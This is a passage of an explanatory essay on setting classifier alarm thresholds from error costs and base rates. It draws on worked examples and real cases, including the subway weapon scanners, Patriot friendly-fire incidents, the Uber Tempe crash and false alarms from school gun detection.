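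McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure when real cases are rare. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Van Calster and colleagues agree with them, writing that there are "no grounds to call AUROC [the ROC area] misleading". The older advice persists. *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026) compares models on credit-card fraud, yeast proteins and ozone levels, where positive cases make up 0.17% to 2.9% of the data. It concludes that the ROC area can mask differences that matter in practice when misses and false alarms are not equally serious. This is compatible with McDermott's argument, which also makes the choice depend on how serious each kind of error is. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026)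 repeats the usual advice cautiously, saying that the precision-recall curve "may be preferable". *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both the ROC area and the precision-recall area for its purpose of finding as many real cases as possible while keeping the share of false alarms below a set limit.

Unlike these researchers, a school will run one product at one threshold. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports no known use of the ROC curve that coherently informs the choice of threshold. The school should ask for recall and the false-alarm rate at the threshold the company proposes, then put them into Bayes' rule with its own base rate.

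### Weapon scanners in the New York subway

In the summer of 2024, New York's police tested weapon scanners made by the company Evolv in the subway. According to City & State (2024), the scanners resemble walk-through metal detectors, and Evolv claims they use sensors and artificial intelligence to distinguish weapons from other items.

The police published their results in a statement of four sentences. As ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports, they carried out 2,749 scans at 20 stations in 30 days. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and raised 118 false alarms. If every knife counts as a correct alarm:

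precision = 12 / (12 + 118) ≈ 9%

The police declined to say whether the 12 knives were illegal or were tools, such as pocket knives, that passengers may carry. If all of them were permitted, no alarm led to an illegal weapon.

The police gave a false positive rate of 4.29%, which is 118 divided by all 2,749 scans. An article on the website of Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College in New York, divided the same 118 by the 130 alarms and gave a "false positive rate of 90%". Both divisions are correct. Because nearly all the scans were of harmless passengers, the police figure is almost the same as the false-alarm rate, and a passenger's chance of a mistaken stop is about 1 in 23. The 90% is 1 minus precision, so an officer can expect about one alarm in eleven to turn up a weapon, even counting knives.

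Nobody can calculate recall from the statement because it doesn't give the number of weapons the scanners missed. Perhaps no scanned passenger carried a gun, or the scanners may have missed one. The statement also omits how many passengers refused a search and how many officers the scanners needed.

ArcaMax reports that Mayor Eric Adams called the programme "very impressive" before the figures came out. The Legal Aid Society, which opposed the programme, called it "objectively a failure". The figures are not enough to determine how well the scanners detect guns, but they are more useful for estimating workload. At the same rate, a million scans would produce about 43,000 false alarms, and millions of people enter the subway every day.

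### Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. In 2003 it used rules that engineers had written rather than machine learning, but Bayes' rule applies to any classifier.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed how Patriot had performed in the invasion of Iraq. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But Patriot batteries also fired on two aircraft from their own side, and three crew members died. (In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its crew took for an enemy one.)

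In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. On those counts, recall was 9 out of 9 and precision was 9 out of 11, or 82%. Patriot's precision was about nine times that of the subway scanners, whose false alarms led to needless searches rather than engagements of friendly aircraft.

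Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, and the batteries fired on two of them, or about one in 20,500. That rate, 0.005%, is 1/200 of the invented school model's false-alarm rate, but it was still too high with so few missiles to detect. The Board puts the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, and says some 60 Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, precision would have been 99.8%, but three people would still have died.

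The two misclassifications were different. The system classed a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew's rules allowed them to fire on one in self-defence. Hawley's 2007 report says the system misclassified the other aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a fuller account, in which radar interference created a track where there was no missile. After the Tornado incident, commanders had put their launchers on standby to get a second look before firing. An officer now ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired at once. Its missile searched for the non-existent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. A count of friendly sorties would have missed this source of error, since the false alarm did not start with an aircraft.

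An operator must authorise each shot in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the skies are more crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using the automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews had used the mode against Iraqi missiles and the Army came to trust it.

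The Board says that Patriot was largely automatic in 2003, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and that its operators were trained to trust the software. Such training encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The system had already misclassified some of what it tracked in operational tests, but Hawley found that the operators' training did not cover this.

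The "identification friend or foe" system, in which friendly aircraft automatically answer a coded radio query, should have provided a second check. The Board found that the version in use performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, but cautioned that the data are often too thin to establish the exact causes of the incidents. It recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing radar information between air-defence systems, and giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. Hawley's team asked for more expert crews and for soldiers, not the automated system, to make the final decision to fire.

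After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft. The order would probably have lowered the batteries' recall, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask permission, but Iraq fired no more missiles for them to engage. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the system's classifications. According to Hawley, it had still not substantially lengthened their training by 2017.

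## Putting a cost on each error and setting the threshold

A needless search in the subway and a missile fired at a friendly aircraft are both false alarms, but one does far more harm than the other. Expected cost takes this into account by multiplying the number of each kind of error by the harm that one such error does:

total cost = misses × C(miss) + false alarms × C(false alarm)

C(miss) is the cost of one miss, and C(false alarm) is the cost of one false alarm. These costs can be measured in units other than money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Only the ratio between the two costs affects which model or threshold is best, so it is simplest to set C(false alarm) to 1 and C(miss) to the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss.

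### Two models with the same F1 score

Suppose a school compares two invented models on the same test images, 90 of which show a gun.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Guns found | 54 | 81 |
| Misses | 36 | 9 |
| False alarms | 6 | 54 |
| F1 score | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Total cost if both errors cost 1 | 42 | 63 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 1 | 726 | 234 |
| Total cost if a false alarm costs 20 and a miss 1 | 156 | 1,089 |

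Model A has a precision of 90% and a recall of 60%, while model B has a precision of 60% and a recall of 90%. Their F1 scores are equal, but their errors differ in total cost. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, B's errors cost 1.5 times as much as A's. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, B's errors cost about a third as much as A's. If a false alarm costs 20 times as much as a miss, they cost seven times as much.

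The school doesn't need an exact cost ratio to choose between the models. Their costs are equal when 36m + 6 = 9m + 54, where m is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, which gives m ≈ 1.8. On these images, B is the better model if a miss is considered at least twice as bad as a false alarm. Harmless images would be far more common at a real school, so both models would raise many more false alarms for each gun, and the break-even ratio would rise in proportion.

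*Mathematics of Data Science* calls maximising F1 a pragmatic way to choose a threshold when nobody knows the impact of each kind of error. If A and B had been the same model at two thresholds, the school could not have used F1 to choose between them.

### When an alarm is worth raising

The same reasoning works for a single image. Let p be the probability that it shows a gun. An alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Silence is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C(miss). If correct decisions cost nothing, the alarm is cheaper when:

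(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss)

Solving for p gives the rule in Elkan's paper:

raise the alarm if p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss, it is 20/21, or about 95%. At a threshold of 1/21, an image that only just triggers an alarm has a 20 in 21 chance of being harmless, and the alarm is still worth raising. A high share of false alarms therefore does not prove that the threshold is wrong.

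Elkan's example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. A single threshold for all cases is therefore a simplification, and a school might reasonably set a different one for the main entrance than for a storeroom.

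Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A widely used data set on German bank loans came with a table that charges the bank 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and nothing for a correct decision. But any refusal leaves the bank's money unchanged, so every refusal should have the same cost. Elkan compares two groups of four customers whose effects on the bank's assets differ by 8, but the difference calculated from the table is 6. The mistake happens not to change the threshold, since under both the faulty table and a corrected one the bank refuses anyone with more than a 1 in 6 chance of default. A school could make a worse mistake by entering a found gun as a gain of 20 and a missed gun as a loss of 20, which counts the same gun twice and moves the threshold from 1/21 to 1/41.

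### Scores that can serve as probabilities

The rule compares a probability with a threshold, but a model's output is only a score between 0 and 1. We can use the score as the probability if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the images that score about 0.8 should show a gun. If only 60% do, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6.

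Developers check whether scores match actual frequencies by sorting test cases into bands by score and comparing the average score in each band with the share of cases that are positive. Van Calster and colleagues describe a cruder check, which divides the total number of positive cases by the sum of the predicted probabilities. The result should be close to 1, but a model can pass this check while overstating high risks and understating low ones.

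Calibration alone does not make a model useful. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecast that gives every case the same probability, the base rate, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help with any decision. However, a model needs to be calibrated only around the threshold. If images that score above 1/21 have more than a 1 in 21 chance of showing a gun, and those that score below it have less, the decisions to raise an alarm are right even if images that score 0.9 show a gun only 60% of the time.

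A poorly calibrated model can lead to worse decisions than using no model. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) cites a model meant to spare men unnecessary prostate biopsies. The model underestimated the risk of cancer, and doctors would have done better to biopsy every man at elevated risk. Developers can often correct such a model without retraining it by fitting a curve on validation data that converts each score into the observed frequency of the outcome.

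### Correcting for a different base rate

The invented company trained its model on images, half of which show a gun. Even if the model's scores are perfectly calibrated on such images, they are far too high for the school. According to Flores and colleagues, developers in medicine also often deliberately train on data that is more balanced than what doctors will see.

Elkan proves a formula for converting the scores, which is simplest in odds:

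odds at the school = odds on the company's data × (base-rate odds at the school / base-rate odds in the company's data)

A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 to 1 in the company's data and 1 to 99,999 at the school, where one image in 100,000 shows a gun. Correcting for this difference gives odds of 99 to 99,999, or a probability of about 0.1%.

Inverting the formula converts a threshold on the true probability into one on the company's score. A threshold of 1/21 is odds of 1 to 20, which corresponds to odds of about 5,000 to 1 on the company's data, or a score of 0.9998. The company's threshold of 0.80 would suit a school that considers one missed gun image as bad as about 25,000 false alarms.

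The error counts support the same conclusion. The table below applies the company's validation results to a year at the school, in which 10 of a million images show a gun. A false alarm has a cost of 1 throughout.

| Threshold (invented) | Expected misses | False alarms | Total cost, miss = 20 | Total cost, miss = 1,000 | Total cost, miss = 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 10 | 0 | **200** | 10,000 | 250,000 |
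| 0.95 | 1.29 | 2,000 | 2,026 | **3,290** | 34,250 |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | 9,000 | 9,009 | 9,470 | **20,750** |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 64,000 | 64,003 | 64,170 | 68,250 |

If a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the school is better off not using the software at any of these three thresholds. The software becomes worth using when a miss is about 230 times as bad, with the threshold at 0.95. The company's choice of 0.80 becomes the best of the three when a miss is about 8,500 times as bad.

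Once the scores are corrected for the setting where the system is used, the right threshold depends only on the costs of the errors, because the corrected probability already includes the base rate.

The correction works only if nothing but the base rate has changed. If the school's pupils carry more umbrellas than the people in the company's pictures, the formula gives the wrong answer.

Some developers try to build the costs into the model by changing the mix of training images. Elkan shows that, to get the effect of a 1/21 threshold, they should keep one harmless image in 20 and leave the cut-off at 0.5. But he argues that changing the mix has little effect on two standard kinds of model, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. He recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards to the model's probabilities. That also lets a buyer change the costs later without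 needing a new model.

### When the school can give only a range of costs

Few schools could say whether a missed gun is as bad as 1,000 false alarms or 25,000, for reasons covered in the next section. A school can still find out whether this uncertainty affects its choice of threshold.

Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, plot each classifier at a fixed threshold as a straight line on a chart. The horizontal axis combines the base rate with the costs:

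x = base rate × C(miss) / [base rate × C(miss) + (1 − base rate) × C(false alarm)]

The vertical axis shows the expected cost as a fraction of what it would be if the classifier got every case wrong:

y = (1 − recall) × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

Each line's height is the false-alarm rate at the left edge, where only false alarms matter, and the share of real cases missed at the right edge, where only misses matter. For the invented model, the line for a threshold of 0.95 rises from 0.002 to 0.129, and the line for 0.80 rises from 0.009 to 0.047. They cross at x ≈ 0.08, which corresponds to the cost ratio of 8,500 at the school's base rate. A school that is sure which side of the crossing its own ratio lies on can choose between the two thresholds without settling the exact figure.

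The chart also has a line for a program that never raises an alarm and one for a program that always does. A classifier is worth using only where its line lies below both. Drummond and Holte show how easily researchers overlook this. They approximately reproduced part of a published experiment comparing ways of training decision trees at four cost ratios, on sonar data and other datasets. At two of the ratios, 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, every tree they trained on the sonar data did worse than giving all cases the same label. The chart's vertical axis shows only a fraction of the worst case, so the chart cannot show how much money the errors will lose or how many injuries they will cause.

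Doctors may find it easier to name a threshold than a cost. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from the risk at which a patient would choose treatment and infer the costs from it. Take a doctor who would perform at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. The threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so this doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The ratio converts false alarms into the same unit as correct ones:

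net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t the threshold. A decision curve plots net benefit for a range of thresholds.

Vickers and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical study of men with a raised level of PSA, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. One in ten has a dangerous cancer. A simple test detects 40% of these cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of the other men, so among 100 men it finds 4 cancers and raises 9 false alarms.

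| Threshold | Net benefit of the test | Net benefit of a biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.018 | −0.125 |

A net benefit of 0.03 is equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. But if a doctor is worried enough about missing a cancer to set the threshold at a 5% risk, biopsying every man has a higher net benefit than using the test to decide.

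Vickers and colleagues insist that doctors should first agree on a reasonable range of thresholds and only then check whether the model beats the alternatives throughout it. People often misread decision curves by looking instead for the threshold at which a model does best. For the ovarian tumour model from the previous section, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries chose a range of 5% to 40%. At 5%, they would accept up to 19 unnecessarily extensive operations for each cancer treated, and at 40%, up to three for every two cancers. If one model has the highest net benefit across such a range, the clinicians don't need to agree on a single threshold.

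### The dispute over threshold-free measures

Much published research doesn't consider the costs of errors. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for two-way classifiers at the two conferences outside healthcare, where more than half of the relevant papers used it. At the healthcare conference, the most common measure was the area under the ROC curve. Accuracy ranks models by expected cost only if both kinds of error cost the same, which in criminal sentencing would mean treating wrongful imprisonment as no worse than wrongful release.

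Flores and colleagues argue that people should choose a performance measure to suit the decision the model will inform. In their scheme, the choice depends on whether the user decides each case separately or can act on only a fixed number of cases, as when a hospital has a limited number of intensive-care beds. It also depends on whether the threshold is known when the model is chosen.

| | Threshold or quota known | Threshold or quota uncertain |
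|---|---|---|
| Each case decided separately | Net benefit | Brier score, log loss |
| Only a fixed number of cases acted on | Precision or recall among the top-scoring cases | ROC area, precision-recall area |

Flores and colleagues think most real uses belong in the top right cell, yet fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score, which is the squared-error loss from the first section averaged over all cases. Using this score amounts to averaging the expected cost over every possible cost ratio, from one where misses are harmless to one where false alarms are harmless. Earlier critics objected that this includes ratios no doctor would consider, so Flores and colleagues derive a version that averages only over a plausible range.

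They tried it on models that predict breast cancer, which doctors use to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Published advice puts the threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3% risk. One of their four models, trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had by far the worst Brier score over the full range of thresholds (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others, where lower is better). Between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best score, with an average cost about 18% lower than the others'. A buyer comparing ROC areas would also have chosen a different model. This is a single data set, but it shows that buyers who use a measure covering irrelevant thresholds can reject the best model for their decision.

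The ROC area has another weakness when users decide each case separately, because it averages over thresholds in a way that depends on how the model's scores are spread out. The model's scores, rather than a doctor or patient, then determine how much a missed cancer counts relative to an unnecessary treatment.

Defenders of the ROC area value it because it does not depend on a threshold. *RadSight* (2026), a study of AI that interprets medical images, uses it because the models' ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones stayed stable in its experiments, while their yes-or-no decisions changed substantially. Measuring ranking separately is useful to a developer, who can move a badly placed threshold but cannot easily fix a model that ranks cases poorly. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend that every study report the ROC area, together with a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted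 probabilities for each outcome, and a measure such as net benefit. They add that no value of the ROC area is high enough to establish that a model is useful.

Unlike a developer, a school choosing between finished products knows at least roughly what its errors cost, so it should compare the products' expected costs across the range of error costs it considers plausible. The area under the ROC curve can help it discard a product that barely distinguishes guns from umbrellas.

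### Referring a case to a person

A system can also pass a doubtful case to a person instead of deciding it. C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out in papers of 1957 and 1970 when this is worthwhile. If a referral costs r and the person is always right, the system should refer a case when r is less than the expected cost of both an alarm and silence:

r / C(miss) < p < 1 − r / C(false alarm)

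Suppose that a missed gun costs 20, a false alarm 1 and a guard's look at the image 0.25. The software should stay silent when the probability of a gun is below 1.25%, raise the alarm when it is above 75%, and ask the guard to look when it is in between. If a look cost more than 20/21, or about 0.95, the software should never ask the guard and should use the single threshold of 1/21 again.

Guards make mistakes, which add to the cost of a referral. If this guard overlooks 5% of guns and mistakes 1% of harmless images for guns, the band shrinks to between 1.4% and 37%. Above 37%, the risk that the guard dismisses a real gun outweighs the false alarms that the check would prevent. This upper limit falls as the cost of a missed gun rises. If that cost is 1,000 instead of 20, the limit is about 1.5%, and above it the school should not let the guard cancel an alarm.

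A referral also takes time, which was the drawback of making Patriot crews ask permission before every shot, so the cost r must include any harm done during the wait.

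## Why the costs of errors are hard to know in advance

The threshold formula needs only two costs, one for a miss and one for a false alarm. A school board may disagree about how large they are, but it knows which two costs it has to estimate. Other systems can go wrong in thousands of ways, and people sometimes learn how harmful an error is only after it has hurt someone.

### A thousand labels, 999,000 confusions

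Suppose a photo service sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. A picture from any category can get any of 999 wrong labels, so there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 possible confusions. Each pair of categories counts twice because the direction of the error matters. A hiker who sees a poisonous mushroom labeled "edible" may eat it and die, while one who sees an edible mushroom labeled "poisonous" only misses out on food.

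If someone supplied a cost for every confusion, the software could choose labels by the same reasoning as it chooses alarms. Write C(2→1) for the cost of giving a picture from category 2 the label of category 1. Then:

expected cost of label 1 = P(2) × C(2→1) + P(3) × C(3→1) + … + P(1,000) × C(1,000→1)

The software calculates the expected cost of each label and posts the label with the lowest. Suppose a mushroom has a 95% probability of being edible, and calling a poisonous mushroom edible costs 1,000 while calling an edible one poisonous costs 1. The expected cost is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for "edible" and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for "poisonous". The software should post "poisonous", even though that label is probably wrong. If all errors cost the same, the most probable label always has the lowest expected cost, so nobody has to specify any costs, which makes equal costs a tempting default.

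At ten seconds per confusion, one person would need about 2,775 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to assign costs to all 999,000 confusions. Stuart Russell points out in *Human Compatible* (2019) that real services have thousands of labels and therefore millions of potentially different costs. With 5,000 labels, there are about 25 million.

Developers can set fewer costs by sorting the labels into groups, such as people, animals and vehicles. Twenty groups need only 400 costs, 380 for confusions between groups and 20 for confusions within them. But then mistaking a person for an animal has the same cost, whichever animal it is.

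### An insult that no label records

In 2015, software engineer Jacky Alciné complained on Twitter that the Google Photos app had labelled him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas.

When Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, the error was a grave insult because racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries. A collection of labelled pictures contains none of that history. A former technical lead at Google later wrote, without citing a public source, that the software had also labelled white people as dogs and seals. If so, those errors caused no comparable outcry, though they would count the same in a table of right and wrong labels.

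Russell thinks Google almost certainly trained its photo-labelling software to assign the same cost to every error, so that calling a person a gorilla was no worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. Suppose the software gave a photo of a person a 60% probability of "gorilla" and a 40% probability of "person" (invented figures). With equal costs, it would post "gorilla". If calling a person a gorilla is 1,000 times as bad as calling a gorilla a person, it should post "gorilla" only when the probability is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

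The other explanation is that the training pictures included too few people with dark skin. A model trained on such pictures might give a photo of a Black man a 99.99% probability of "gorilla", which would pass even the stricter threshold. Both explanations could be true. The scores the model gave Alciné's photos would help to distinguish them, but no full public account exists, and Russell says it is unclear exactly how the error occurred.

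The two explanations would require different repairs. More varied training pictures would improve the probabilities, while assigning a higher cost to the error would change how the software uses them. Business 2 Community, a news site, quotes a promise of "better recognition of dark-skinned faces", which fits the second explanation. Users saw a cruder repair, in which Google stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. According to Russell, by early 2018 the app responded to a very clear picture of a gorilla with two babies with the message that it was "not seeing this clearly yet".

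The block was still in place eight years after Alciné's complaint, The New York Times reported in *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). The newspaper searched a collection of 44 images. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), the app found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the images showed primates.

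Google has since added a second kind of search, Ask Photos, which runs on its Gemini AI models. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* says users must opt in and otherwise keep the classic search. It doesn't mention gorillas, so it is unclear whether the block remains in either version.

Google had reason to be careful, because by its own count nearly half a billion people search their photos in the app every month. An error affecting one in a million of them would still reach about 500 people. The block prevents one terrible kind of false alarm by making the app miss every picture of a gorilla. Most users lose little, since they can still find their zoo pictures by date or place.

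### One second of delay in a self-driving car

A self-driving car cannot avoid mistakes by delaying a decision, because it keeps moving in the meantime. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat, when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's records. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

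| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
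| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency, one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

Uber's engineers had deliberately programmed the software to delay braking for one second after it detected an emergency, or until the operator took over. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would make extreme manoeuvres to avoid a danger that didn't exist.

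Needless braking is dangerous. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These figures don't establish that sudden braking caused any of the collisions, but engineers would understandably want to avoid it.

Waiting for a second works like raising a threshold. False alarms that clear within that second no longer trigger the brakes, but the car reacts later to real hazards. At 43 mph, it travels about 19 metres in that time. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, which takes about 16 mph off the speed for each second of full braking. Braking during the lost second would have taken off less, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. While it waited, the car slowed only from 43.2 to 40.5 mph, and that was for a right turn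 ahead on its route.

When the delay ended, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The NTSB found that this increased the risk of testing on public roads.

The delay followed a series of other errors. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new, stationary object, although she was walking steadily across the road. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps the earlier positions when the classification changes.

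Moving a threshold or adding a delay in a given system reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better tracking, as in that repair, can let the system brake earlier for real hazards without braking more for imaginary ones.

Uber's engineers could not have known from the software alone how much harm the delay would do, because that depended on the operator. The software gave no alert when the delay began, and the design relied on the operator to notice the danger and brake. For about five of the last six seconds before the crash, she was looking down towards the centre console. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or soften it.

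Another safeguard, the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

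### Who sets the threshold and who bears the cost

The woman in Tempe had no part in deciding how long Uber's software should wait. Pupils are in a similar position when a school installs gun-detection software. Within nine months in 2025, such software from the American company Omnilert made the news both for missing a gun and for raising a false alarm.

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old shot dead a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, wounded another pupil and then killed himself. Omnilert's gun-detection software was running on the school's cameras but raised no alarm before the shooting. School officials said the gunman was not close enough to the cameras, and the company said the gun was not visible on them. If the company is right, no alarm threshold would have helped, and a test on labelled images would not have revealed the problem, because recall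 counts only guns that appear in an image.

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged a 16-year-old boy who had been holding an empty crisp packet outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore. The school district's safety staff looked at the images, saw no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal did not know it had been cancelled and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, made the boy kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had worked as intended.

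A company that sells gun detection has a strong reason to fear misses. One missed gun can lead to deaths and ruin the product's reputation, while most false alarms take up a few seconds of a staff member's time. A boy who may end up kneeling in front of armed police has reason to weigh the errors differently. Suppose both give a miss a weight of 1,000, but the company gives a false alarm a weight of 1 and the boy gives it 100. Applying the formula correctly, the company gets a threshold of about 0.1% and the boy gets one of 100/1,100, or about 9%.

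The Baltimore case also shows that the cost of a typical false alarm can be a misleading guide to the average cost. Suppose that at the invented school, 999 in 1,000 false alarms waste a clerk's time and cost 1 each, while one in 1,000 brings armed police and costs 5,000. The average cost is then (999 + 5,000) / 1,000, or about 6. A board that had judged a miss to be as bad as 25,000 ordinary false alarms would now find it as bad as only about 4,200 average ones. That change moves the best of the company's three thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95.

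Nobody can calculate the average harm from a mistaken alert using the model's test results, because it depends on how often such an alert gets past the people who are supposed to stop it and on what the police do when they arrive.

Averages also don't show who is harmed. The same total cost could come from thousands of small interruptions spread over the whole school, or from a few armed searches, all of boys who carry their phones in a certain way. Parents probably wouldn't see these outcomes as equal, even though their expected cost is the same.

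### When the situation changes the cost

Even if a school settles all these questions, it settles them for an ordinary day, and the cost of an error can depend on when it happens. A clear example comes from a warning system that used no machine learning. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a Soviet bunker near Moscow reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

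He later said that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was also new, and ground radar didn't confirm the launches. Investigators afterwards blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Three weeks before this false alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were the worst they had been for years. Leaders who already expect an attack are more likely to act on a warning. In a calmer year, the same false report might have led to half an hour of anxious checking. Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had confirmed the report, so even now nobody can say how much harm the false alarm could have caused.

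Tension makes a real attack more likely and a false alarm more dangerous. These changes push the threshold in opposite directions, so the net effect is not obvious without a calculation.

Suppose the invented school receives a threat by telephone. On an ordinary day, the odds that an image shows a gun are about 1 to 100,000. The board considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm is worth raising once the odds reach 1 to 1,000. An image must contain enough evidence to multiply the starting odds by 100. After the threat, the starting odds rise to 1 to 1,000. Because armed officers are now searching the corridors, the board considers a false alarm 50 times as bad as usual. An alarm is then worth raising only once the odds reach 1 to 20, but the evidence needs to multiply the new starting odds by only 50. The school should accept weaker evidence from the cameras that day, even though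 each false alarm would do much more harm. If the board had considered a false alarm 200 times as bad, the school should have demanded stronger evidence than usual.

A threshold that the company sets at the factory cannot adjust to such changes. Similarly, Patriot's automatic mode suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The value of a correct alarm can change too. After the shooting in Nashville, Omnilert's software detected the guns of the officers who had come to help and raised alarms, which a confusion matrix would count as true positives.

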